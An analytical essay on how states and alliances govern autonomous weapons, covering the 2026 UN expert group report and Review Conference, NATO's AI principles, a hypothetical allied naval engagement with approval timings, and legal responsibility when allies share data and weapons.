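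The central requirement survived with a small change of wording. The American delegation praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL, and Turkey had used the same word order before the adoption. In that order, "human" describes judgement directly and control only by implication. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, had urged states to apply the word to both. The order matters because American diplomats had refused the term "human control" in March, and the new wording avoids it. The United States also gave some ground. It has now joined a consensus that control and human judgement are necessary for complying with IHL, after telling the group in May 2025 that IHL contained no such requirement.

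Italy's delegate said that, under the report, people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". That matches the answer several allies had given the chair in May 2025. If Italy's description is accurate, the report accepts bounded missions more openly than the December draft did.

France pointed out that the report sets no limit on a system changing its own mission parameters, requires no legal review of modified weapons, gives no technical detail on testing, and contains little on how to put accountability into practice. The first gap is the most serious for bounded missions, which depend on the weapon keeping to its limits. A state that lets its drones adjust their own limits can now easily accept the common text, although an attack whose effects nobody could anticipate would still be unlawful.

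Human Rights Watch noted that the report also omitted the references to design and development, the reference to ethical considerations, and the extension to international law beyond IHL. The chair described the remaining scope as international law "applicable in armed conflict", which could be slightly broader than IHL or just another name for it. The report also dropped a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) recorded in a working paper that the draft included this requirement by August 2026. None of those four words had been in the December text, so they were added and removed within nine months, and a comparison with that text alone would miss the change.

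It is harder to establish what happened to the mission limits. On 1 September the draft still contained the limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements, along with the power to deactivate the weapon. The chair later said that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and gives relevant measures, so some of the list remains. But Panama regretted the loss of some measures on applying human judgement and control in practice.

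| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the delegations' wording |
| When people exercise it | Not stated | Directly or indirectly, by Italy's account |
| Chain of command | Responsible chain, human legal assessment, regard for ethics | Chain still in the draft on 3 September; ethics removed |
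| Limits on targets, time, area and number | Included | Still in the draft on 1 September; some practical measures removed later |
| System changing its own mission parameters | Not significantly, without human intervention | Absent |
| Timely deactivation or self-deactivation | Included | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent | In the draft by August, then removed |
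| Legal review | New and modified weapons | No provision for modified weapons |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States to refrain | Removed on 3 September |

The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed. Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group should read it, according to a UN transcript. A weapon counts if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers built it for. But the definition treats a "specific group of targets" differently. The phrase covers targets that the people planning the attack have determined, such as a particular formation, but not a class of objects from which the weapon chooses.

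On that reading, a drone ordered to strike any radar lorry of a certain model inside the rectangle is an autonomous weapon, but one ordered to strike the two lorries that scouts found this afternoon might not be, even if it selects which to hit first. Two allies flying the same drone could therefore disagree about whether the UN text applies to it because they wrote their orders differently.

### The last day of the talks

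Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among them. The most detailed account is a Washington Post investigation, which Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The newspaper relied on documents and on three people with knowledge of the talks. It reported that the final session was closed to civil-society observers and that the UN cameras were off. It also reported that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of people in other delegations, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

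The newspaper listed among the deletions a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported the same deletion. It seems doubtful that a late draft required a review of each target, which would have made this the only clause to rule out bounded missions altogether. The December draft had nothing so strict, and neither did Human Rights Watch's list of the draft's main points three days before the end. The closest clause required a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander can assess those effects before a bounded mission begins. The journalists may have paraphrased that clause, in which case the two governments removed less than the headline suggests.

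Washington and Moscow were not behind every cut. A day earlier, the chair had removed the clause on making and transferring unlawful weapons and left it for future negotiations. He explained in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

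The American delegation gave a milder explanation for some of the gaps, saying that the group had run out of time on questions such as when a state should review a modified weapon. Domestic policy may also have played a part. The Washington Post observed that several of the deleted provisions resemble rules in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The president ordered an update to the directive in June, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September. The United States may not have wanted to endorse abroad the rules it was rewriting at home, although nobody has shown that this was its motive.

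### Counting the states that want to negotiate

Several counts of support exist, and they measure different things. The narrowest covers states that would start negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the total at 76 by 4 September 2026. Of these states, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The total was 46 at the end of 2025, then rose by 26 in March 2026 and by four in September.

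For the joint statement that Brazil read out in September 2025, a count of 42 states is better supported than 39. Automated Decision Research and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* both give 42, while some accounts give 39, the figure behind "France, Germany and 37 others". The counts most likely differ because people made them at different times as the list grew. By November 2025, when the same statement became a working paper, it had 44 names.

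More states, 130 by Automated Decision Research's count, have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument at one time or another. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure of 98 for the midpoint of the November conference. A state can want a treaty in principle without accepting this text as the start of one, while some of the 76 accepted it without ever having explicitly supported a legal instrument.

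These counts don't measure how many states agree on whether a human must approve each action. France and Germany were ready to negotiate in 2025, but also told the expert group that direct control is not always necessary. Other supporters may want a treaty because they hope it will require more human control.

### The November conference

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days and ended on Saturday 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority early in the week backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which favours a treaty, and the account is unhappy in tone, but it follows the wording almost hour by hour.

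By Thursday evening delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it was reduced to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

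Løvold describes Russia as playing the larger part in that final night, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia. The 2028 deadline remained. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

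The words "by consensus" have the clearest effect in that phrase. Any one party can block the instrument or insist that it be non-binding, so the 70 parties that were ready to negotiate cannot outvote the few that were not. Allies planning an operation before 2028 should assume that the Geneva talks will not produce a common rule on approval by then, and they may not produce one later either.

### NATO's six principles

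NATO, a smaller group whose members are allies, reached agreement sooner. Its first AI strategy, in October 2021, set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. The alliance kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. The principles are political commitments and are not legally binding. They cover all military AI, from software that schedules lorry repairs to software that selects targets.

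Governability sounds most like a rule about human control. It requires AI applications to allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for stepping in, for instance by deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording is close to that of a principle the Pentagon had adopted for itself in 2020.

On the plain, all three arrangements could meet this standard. An operator's approval, a supervisor's veto and a stop condition for nearby vehicles are each a way to avoid hitting the broken-down bus. The principle describes what people must be able to do about a weapon, but not who must do it, when, or whether anyone has to be watching.

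The principle of responsibility calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but it leaves each government to decide what is "appropriate". It can therefore be read as allowing both an American officer's order that sets a bounded mission and an ally's rule that a colonel must approve each strike.

The list does include three of the ideas that were cut from the UN report: reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States accepted them in NATO in 2021, but they were cut from the UN text in 2026 after what Human Rights Watch describes as American and Russian pressure. When the chair introduced his revised draft on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed concepts in IHL. A government may be willing to promise its allies reliable software but refuse a UN text that could one day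 make that promise a legal duty. The September deletions therefore probably change less for NATO members than for Australia, Japan or South Korea, which are outside the alliance.

In October 2022 NATO added an autonomy implementation plan to help its members adopt autonomous systems and use them together in line with the six principles. Defence ministers also created a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice, beginning with a certification standard. A German officer could learn from a certificate that someone has tested an ally's drone against a known standard, but not whether the ally's crew will wait for approval, because that depends on the crew's orders and the mode they select.

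### The summit in Spain

A wider group of governments has met since 2023 in a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of non-binding principles. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea were among them, but the United States and China were not. The principles affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage clear chains of command, but again set no rule on who approves a strike or when. They also encourage governments to tell one another how they oversee such weapons, as far as national security allows. This would be the most useful commitment for partners if the national security exception did not cover most of what they need to know.

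## What happens when allies with different rules share one operation?

Different national rules cause little trouble while each ally detects, decides and fires on its own. They start to matter when one ally's weapon depends on another's data or permission, as can easily happen in a naval group under attack.

### Three warships beside a shipping lane

Suppose three allied warships are sailing beside a busy shipping lane, close enough to defend one another. State A's frigate has the best radar. State B's destroyer carries most of the interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. State C's ship runs the network, whose software merges the radar pictures and assigns a weapon to each threat.

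State A requires one of its officers to approve each engagement. It applies the same rule to its data, so nobody in the group may fire at anything A's radar has found until an officer from A agrees. This is a national caveat, a restriction that a state places on what its own forces may do within a coalition. State B lets its weapons engage anything that matches a target profile inside a set area that excludes the shipping lane. State C treats shooting at an attacker as self-defence, so its captain needs no specific order to do it.

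The ships are invented, but the three rules come from *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026). Oktenli argues that on a shared network such rules "do not resolve into one; they collide".

State C's rule has some precedent. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), the standing rules of engagement for US forces cover both the inherent right of self-defence and the use of force to accomplish a mission. Allies can still disagree about when self-defence begins. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) examines how states differed over self-defence and "hostile intent" in Afghanistan. If a speedboat turned towards the group, C's captain might see an attacker while A's captain saw a lost fisherman.

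### Sixty-seven seconds or two hundred

The radar on A's frigate detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. On another day the radar detects a drone 10 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, which gives the group 200 seconds.

An officer on A's frigate needs 25 seconds to approve a shot by that frigate. If the request comes from another nation's ship, approval takes 90 seconds, because the message has to reach the right officer, who must then make sense of a picture from the other nation's system. Suppose B's destroyer is in position to fire. B's rules don't require approval, but A's caveat requires a referral.

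This works well against the drone, which is still 5.5 kilometres and 110 seconds away when the answer arrives. It is too slow for the missile, which arrives 23 seconds before the answer.

| Who fires, and who approves | Time to decide | Drone (200 seconds) | Missile (67 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fires, if A had no caveat | None | 200 seconds left | 67 seconds left |
| A fires, A's officer approves | 25 seconds | 175 seconds left | 42 seconds left |
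| B fires, A's officer approves by referral | 90 seconds | 110 seconds left | 23 seconds too late |
| B's officer checks, then refers to A's | 115 seconds | 85 seconds left | 48 seconds too late |

Neither state changed its rules between the drone and the missile, but the referral works only if the threat is detected further away than it can travel in 90 seconds, which is 4.5 kilometres for the drone and 27 for the missile. Any claim that two allies' rules are compatible should therefore specify the threat. Detecting the missile at 40 kilometres would leave 43 seconds after the referral, but a missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon of a ship's radar until it is roughly 25 to 30 kilometres away, which would leave ten seconds at best. To detect it earlier, the group would need an aircraft or another ship further out, perhaps from a fourth state with its own caveat.

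The number of drones also matters. If three arrive together and A's officer handles the referrals one at a time, the answers come after 90, 180 and 270 seconds. The last is 70 seconds too late, so a procedure that passed a test with one drone would fail against three.

If anything, these timings are generous. During the attacks on Red Sea shipping by the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, the commander of the American destroyer USS Mason said that the crew could see ballistic missiles when they were one to two minutes away. He had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. The remaining time is needed to track the missile and get an interceptor to it. The 67 seconds in the example must cover those steps too, and a captain with 15 seconds to decide could not complete the 25-second procedure.

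### Gaps in the defence

The group can still defend itself under A's caveat. A's frigate could fire its own interceptor with 42 seconds to spare, or C's captain could shoot in self-defence. The gap in the defence appears when A has run out of interceptors and C is too far away, leaving B's destroyer with the only shot.

A gap can also arise when the network assigns the missile to the wrong ship. C's software might assign it to B because B is closest, wait 30 seconds for an approval that cannot come in time, and then reassign it to A. That leaves A 37 seconds, and its officer uses 25 of them. An interceptor launched with 12 seconds left may still hit, but A would have had far better odds if the software had accounted for the caveat and assigned the missile to A first.

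An incident in the Red Sea shows how gaps arise between allied forces even when people make every decision. In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone and missed. The frigate belonged to a European Union mission. The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* reports that this mission was outside the command and communications structure of the American-led operation nearby. Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024) reports that the Germans had asked nearby allies about the drone, which had its transponder off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *German Navy Mistakenly Fires Missiles at USAF MQ-9 Over Red Sea* quotes Germany's defence minister saying that the frigate fired "consistent with the rules of engagement" after failing to make contact. The Pentagon's spokesman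 understood that the two missions coordinated daily.

More caution about approval would not obviously have saved the drone, because someone asked and someone decided, but the crew did not know the drone was American. The same seems true of a worse incident on 2 March 2026, when, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down American F-15E fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the suspects included at least one Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot aboard. All six American aviators survived. Both incidents are evidence that allies fail to identify each other under pressure, but neither shows that different national rules on autonomy caused the failure.

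### One ally's data in another ally's strike

Suppose a small boat leaves the shipping lane and speeds towards the group. B's bounded mission covers boats as well as missiles. The boat enters the set area and matches the profile, and B's weapon sinks it before anyone on A's frigate has looked at the screen. A's caveat should have prevented this because A's radar found the boat. But C's software merges the tracks, and a merged track has no label showing whose radar it came from. A has therefore provided the initial detection for a strike that its own rules forbid.

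The Cove illustrates the problem with an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI tool. The ally's intelligence staff have studied the target for sixteen hours, but the commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The legal officer answers, the commander puts a question to the ally's staff, and the strike goes ahead without apparent harm to civilians. The article adds that, in practice, Australians in this position use whichever standard the ally has built into the tool. It offers no data for this, but the claim is plausible given how little time the commander has.

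An ally that dislikes how others use its data can stop supplying it. This has happened, although not over autonomous weapons. In November 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped telling the United States about suspected drug-trafficking boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The US Secretary of State called the report false without saying why. According to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, Canada told Washington not to use its information for the strikes, and Colombia suspended sharing altogether. Having a person approve each strike would not have resolved the dispute, because it was about whether the strikes were lawful at all.

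If A withdrew its data, everyone in the naval group would have less time to respond. If B's radar could detect the missile only at 12 kilometres, the warning would shrink from 67 seconds to 40. A captain who takes 25 seconds to approve a shot would then have 15 left. B and C would be tempted to rely more on automatic fire, so A's protest might increase the very practice it opposed.

### Taking over another nation's weapon

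B also has an armed, uncrewed boat in the area. The boat loses its link to the destroyer, and A's frigate, which is closer, takes control. The boat is still set to engage targets by itself, which A does not allow. If A's operator leaves that setting unchanged, A is running a bounded mission. If the operator switches the boat to approval mode, it will hold fire until someone approves the shot, but C's captain may still be counting on it to fire immediately.

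Handovers like this are already technically possible. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli's other article on the subject, notes that the navies of Australia, Britain and the United States, partners in the AUKUS security pact, have shown that they can control one another's autonomous craft. The rules are less advanced. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a research question posed by US Air Force headquarters, asks what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system and how a coalition should handle differing rules of engagement. The request for research suggests that officers at the headquarters have no settled answer.

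Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* explains why the problem is fairly new. Allies wrote their standards for exchanging data on the assumption that a person would decide to fire, with authority from that person's national chain of command. Pilots who changed squadrons brought their orders and nationality with them. When an uncrewed boat changes operators, it brings only its settings, which the new operator may not know how to read.

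### What an enemy could learn

An enemy could first send cheap drones at the group and time the responses. After a few nights it might notice that B's destroyer fires at once inside a certain area, that A's frigate takes about 25 seconds to respond, and that some drones survive for a minute and a half. It could then send a missile from the side where B depends on A's radar, or along the shipping lane, where B's weapons hold fire.

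Oktenli predicts this kind of probing and argues that an enemy could learn the allies' rules from the pattern of their responses. There is some evidence of probing. An American admiral in the Red Sea told the same television report that Houthi surveillance drones often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack, and his staff concluded that the Houthis were using them to improve their aim. By that account, the Houthis were probing to find the ships, not to map differences between national rules. A single nation's fleet also has habits that an enemy can study. A mixed group may even be harder to read, because the enemy cannot easily tell which ship will respond, or whether a slow response came from a rule or a distracted crew.

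### A state drawn into somebody else's escalation

The boat that B sank was a neighbouring country's patrol vessel with a crew of eight. That country's government treats the allies as one group and fires at the nearest ship, which is A's. Nobody in A's government chose to attack this country, but A's sailors must now defend themselves against it.

When one alliance member uses a shared system under its own permissive rule, it commits more cautious members to consequences they never authorised. Oktenli describes this as escalation "through diffusion". The July article applies the idea to countries under American protection, where an ally's escalation could draw in the United States before it could consult anyone.

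An ally can be drawn into a partner's war even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In early 2026 Britain refused to let the United States use British bases for its war against Iran. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* attributes the refusal partly to legal worries about complicity. On 1 March the prime minister allowed the bases to be used for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles at source, and insisted in the UK government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026) that "we are not joining these strikes". By 20 March the permission also covered attacks on missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Iran did not accept the distinction and regarded the use of the bases as "participating in aggression", according to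 *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars.

Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could maintain a purely defensive limit in a theatre of war. Still, British ministers had time to refuse, take legal advice, change their minds and publish their reasons. In the naval group, B's weapon would already have acted by the time A's ministers learned they had a decision to make. Autonomy would add this loss of time for consultation, which is so far a forecast.

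### Breaking a policy and breaking the law

If A complains that B's strike broke the rules, it matters whether A means its own rules of engagement or the law. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, as the International Institute of Humanitarian Law notes in its handbook on rules of engagement. If the patrol vessel was attacking the group and B took the required precautions, sinking it without an officer's approval may have violated A's policy without being unlawful. A could protest, withhold its radar data or withdraw from the operation, but it could not accuse B of an international wrong just because A's own officers would have needed permission.

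Conversely, an officer from A could approve every shot and still break the law by approving one at an obvious fishing boat. C also cannot make an unlawful strike lawful by calling it self-defence. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, notes in its commentary on state responsibility that self-defence does not excuse breaches of IHL.

The distinction blurs when allies disagree about what the law requires, as Germany and the United States do over human control. Just Security's *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare Facilitates Interoperability* says that influential maritime powers also differ over how to interpret the rules of naval warfare. No court will settle such a question during an operation, so A's lawyers will apply A's reading when they advise on what A's forces may do.

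Outsiders often cannot tell whether law or policy made an ally hold back. A British minister told Parliament that support to allies depends on both "the legal basis and policy rationale", as UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases* reports. This matters for planning because a minister can waive a policy but not the law.

### Who answers for the strike?

Suppose the boat was carrying fishermen, and B's strike was unlawful because nobody had tested the target profile on fishing boats. Oktenli identifies three candidates for responsibility, and complains that nobody designates one in advance: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, and the commander whose network settings determined when the weapon could fire. But responsibility need not fall on only one of them, because several states can each be responsible for their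 own part in the same strike.

B's responsibility is the easiest to establish. Under the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. B's officers activated the weapon, so B could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the radar.

A's position depends on Article 16, which makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if it did it itself. The commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrong. The help must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential. A radar track that guided the weapon would probably meet that test.

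If B's strike was lawful, A is not responsible under Article 16, even if the strike violated A's policy. If the strike was unlawful but A did not know that B's weapon misidentified fishing boats as attackers, A is not normally responsible either, because a state that helps another does not assume the risk of every misuse. But if B's weapon has sunk three fishing boats this month and A keeps supplying the data, A is much more likely to be responsible.

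How much trouble this causes depends on what "intended" means, which lawyers dispute. Just Security's article on the Caribbean strikes argues that a state has the required intent if it shares intelligence knowing that a partner plans unlawful strikes and that the intelligence will help, even if it does not want the unlawful result. The article argues that no state could plausibly plead ignorance after some twenty strikes and an American promise of more. It adds that under human rights law, consciously taking the risk of contributing to unlawful strikes could be enough.

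Because B's system acts at machine speed, nobody on A's frigate can learn about a particular strike in the seconds before it happens. A can only know how the system usually behaves: its error rate, its target profile, and what it has hit before. Some lawyers argue that deliberately not asking can count as knowing. A cautious ally therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to examine its partners' weapons before connecting its radar to them.

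Sharing data can also be unlawful in itself. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, gives the example of a state that passes intelligence to a third country in breach of a treaty with the state that supplied it. If A had given its radar data to B on binding terms that excluded C, B would break that agreement by putting the data on C's network, even if nobody fired a shot.

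C ran the network, and it could be responsible under Article 17 if it knowingly directed and controlled B's unlawful act. Software that only suggests a ship for the job would hardly meet that test, but an order to fire from C's commander might. If B had placed its crew at C's disposal, so that they acted with C's governmental authority, Article 6 would treat their conduct as C's. That article concerns organs of a state, meaning people and institutions, so it does not obviously cover an uncrewed boat transferred without personnel. B would remain responsible for its own unlawful act even if A or C also had to answer for assisting or directing it.

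The accountability gap that Oktenli describes is therefore mostly a gap in the evidence. Investigators would need to know whose radar supplied the track, who chose the settings and what each officer knew, but three governments would hold the classified records.

### Do commanders already settle this?

In two articles, Oktenli argues that allies have enabled their machines to exchange data and operate as a single system, but have not worked out whose permission that system needs before it uses force. NATO's principles do not settle which member's rule prevails when two members' systems act in the same second. The August article sets out the problem, and the July one explains why it might weaken deterrence. They count as one researcher's view, not two independent findings. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already raised parts of the same problem, warning that AI could shorten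 the time leaders have to decide and that political barriers could stop allies from sharing the data these systems need.

Oktenli's evidence that allies differ is weaker than it looks. The August article contrasts American policy with Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal weapons that are "entirely" outside human control. But B's weapon is not entirely outside human control, since a commander set its limits, and Germany has told the UN that direct control is not always necessary. Rules of engagement and national caveats are more likely to cause a clash.

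A naval officer might reply that coalitions have dealt with national caveats for decades and that somebody is in command. Before the group sails, its staff would ask about A's caveat, see that 90 is more than 67, and assign the missiles to ships that can act without referral. A could still deal with the drones. Oktenli anticipates this reply and answers that the purpose of autonomy is to act faster than a commander can decide. NATO's targeting procedure goes through deliberate phases, with points at which a commander decides, and is too slow for an incoming missile.

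That answer leaves out the decisions a commander makes in advance. A commander who decides the day before which ship covers which threat, and in what mode, is still exercising command. Existing procedures can probably handle every conflict the staff have noticed, and Oktenli concedes that allied staffs already negotiate such matters informally.

The reply is less convincing for conflicts that nobody noticed. A may keep part of its rules secret, or change them overnight after an accident. B's destroyer may leave for repairs and be replaced by a ship with a different caveat. Software may reassign a target in a way no planner expected. The Australian commander in The Cove's account settled the question by inventing a procedure on the spot, and the author thinks it was lucky that the procedure was the right one. The Hessen belonged to a mission that reportedly coordinated with the Americans every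 day, but it still fired at an American drone.

Oktenli says machine-speed conflict within an alliance is "not yet a live crisis", and the documented cases support this. Allies have fired on each other by mistake, withheld intelligence and restricted the use of their bases, but people made those decisions. A strike in which one ally's autonomous weapon acts on a second ally's data, under a rule the second ally forbids, is still hypothetical.

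AI may make some coordination easier. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* reports NATO official Marco Criscuolo's view that software could eventually translate between different militaries' standards, so allies would not need to spend as much on agreeing common ones. Such software might immediately alert B's destroyer that A requires approval, but it would not help A's officer answer in less than 67 seconds.

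## How can a coalition reconcile its members' rules?

For decades, coalitions have mostly worked around their members' conflicting rules rather than reconciling them. They have written the differences down, let each state refuse particular tasks, and planned around the gaps. Armies developed these practices for human decision-makers, and the practices only partly suit forces that use AI.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

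The best-documented case is the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald) draws on about 85 interviews with officers and officials to explain how national restrictions worked there. NATO wrote common rules of engagement, and states could opt out of the parts they disliked. Germany attached "Special Remarks" that prohibited lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent". German soldiers therefore could not shoot at attackers who had begun to move away, even if the attackers were only moving to a better position.

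NATO commanders knew of between 50 and 80 such restrictions. Some kept troops in one region or out of offensive operations. Others required officers to consult their own capital. In 2004 Canadian forces needed approval from Ottawa for any unusually risky operation, and the answer sometimes took 24 hours or more. The Canadian general who led the NATO effort in Kabul occasionally had to find another country's troops while he waited for Ottawa to decide. Several Canadian officers said that in 2008 a French team and the Afghan battalion it was mentoring reached an important operation about a day late because the team had to ask Paris for permission.

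States normally told NATO and the other contingents about their official caveats but were less open about unofficial ones, which allies sometimes discovered only in a crisis. Some units also held back on their own initiative because they feared a political row at home. More than one senior commander called unstated caveats "insidious".

Allies spent years urging one another to drop caveats, with limited success. Saideman and Auerswald attribute many caveats to domestic politics. In a coalition government, the less enthusiastic parties agree to send troops only on conditions, and nobody wants to renegotiate afterwards. Of the eight larger contingents from countries that had coalition governments for at least part of the war, only Denmark's had no significant caveats. Canada could change faster because the decision lay largely with one officer. After a new chief of the defence staff took over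 in 2005, a Canadian commander found that "everything I did over there was notification, not approval". In effect, Canada had moved a general, rather than a drone, from per-action approval to a bounded mission.

### The red card

Each contingent in Afghanistan also had an officer who held its "red card", the authority to tell the coalition that the country could not or would not take part in an operation. In air campaigns, the holder may judge individual targets. Utrecht University describes a team of legal and intelligence experts supporting the holder, who consider whether they are allowed to strike a target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the weapons available.

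A red card is per-action approval by a state, and it fails for the same reasons as approval by an operator. In June 2015 a Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija killed at least 70 civilians. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) summarises an official commission's findings. The Dutch red card holder had no Dutch intelligence about the target, no means of verifying the American information and no Dutch military lawyer present. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance chose and developed targets, then passed them to other countries to strike. The Dutch military had foreseen the problem and written doctrine about it in late 2014, but changed nothing in practice.

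The holder did know that the damage might exceed the official estimate, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars also learned that at least one other ally had refused the strike because of the available intelligence. The refusal kept that ally out of the strike but did not protect the people of Hawija, because the coalition had other aircraft. A red card protects civilians only if no other state carries out the strike. Software that reassigns a refused target to the next available weapon would pass it on within a second, and the next state might never learn that anyone had refused. A coalition could easily keep that state informed by attaching each refusal, and the reason for it, to the target's file.

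The Dutch failure had little to do with speed. The Dutch government counts just over 2,100 uses of weapons by its F-16s across two deployments totalling 33 months, or about two a day. A properly staffed team could check two strikes a day carefully, but not forty proposals in ten minutes. At that rate, a red card holder would have to judge the system beforehand instead of each target.

The Netherlands now plans to settle more matters, such as the reporting of civilian casualties, before a coalition forms. To do this, its defence ministry wants letters of intent from the countries Dutch forces regularly fight beside. Just Security reports that a later ministry committee recommended assessing how much time passes between the last intelligence update and the use of a weapon. That interval is one of the most useful things a partner could ask about a bounded mission.

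### The cluster munitions precedent

Allies have also had to work together when a treaty binds only some of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets over an area. It has 112 members, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), but the United States, Greece, Poland, Romania and Turkey, all in NATO, have not joined and either produce the weapons or reserve the right to. Article 1 of the treaty text held by the United Nations bars members from using cluster munitions and from acting to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. A member that shared a headquarters with American forces could easily have broken that rule.

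Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in operations with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids to members. The ICRC's *Interoperability and National Legislation* explains that some states would not have joined without this article. In return, members must tell those partners about their own obligations, encourage them to join, and make their best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons. A member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is entirely its own. An officer from a member state can therefore ask an American aircraft to stop a column of tanks, but cannot ask it to use cluster bombs if the member state alone chooses the munition.

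Members disagree about many of the acts that fall between taking part in joint operations and requesting the use of banned weapons. The ICRC considers it inconsistent with the treaty to transport the weapons, train others to use them or let an ally store them on a member's territory. It also objects to ordering their use, though not to passing an order down a chain of command. New Zealand's law protects soldiers who merely take part in operations with a non-member. Ireland says its exemption covers only help that is inadvertent or has a remote or indirect connection with the banned act. The United States sent at least five shipments of cluster shells to Ukraine through Germany, a member, between July 2023 and April 2024, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Cluster Munitions Convention under threat as civilians continue to pay the price*.

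Britain thinks the arrangement works. In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025), Lord Godson cited a study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School which concluded that the ban on assistance applies at all times, even in joint operations. He asked whether British forces were open to legal challenge. The minister, Lord Collins, was satisfied that they were not, and said they had operated effectively with all their allies since 2010, including in combat. That is decent evidence that Article 21 makes joint operations possible, but it doesn't show that the article discourages anyone from using the weapons. Article 21 was meant to let members tolerate their partners' weapons, but Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a few members had also used it to oppose a declaration condemning all use of cluster munitions, arguing that the declaration would be incompatible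 with their right to fight alongside non-members.

The precedent applies only loosely to autonomous weapons. No treaty forbids bounded missions, so a state that requires approval for each strike needs no treaty exemption to work with one that doesn't. It still has to follow its own policy and the general law on assisting unlawful acts. Allies would need a provision like Article 21 if the Geneva talks produced a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and only some allies joined it.

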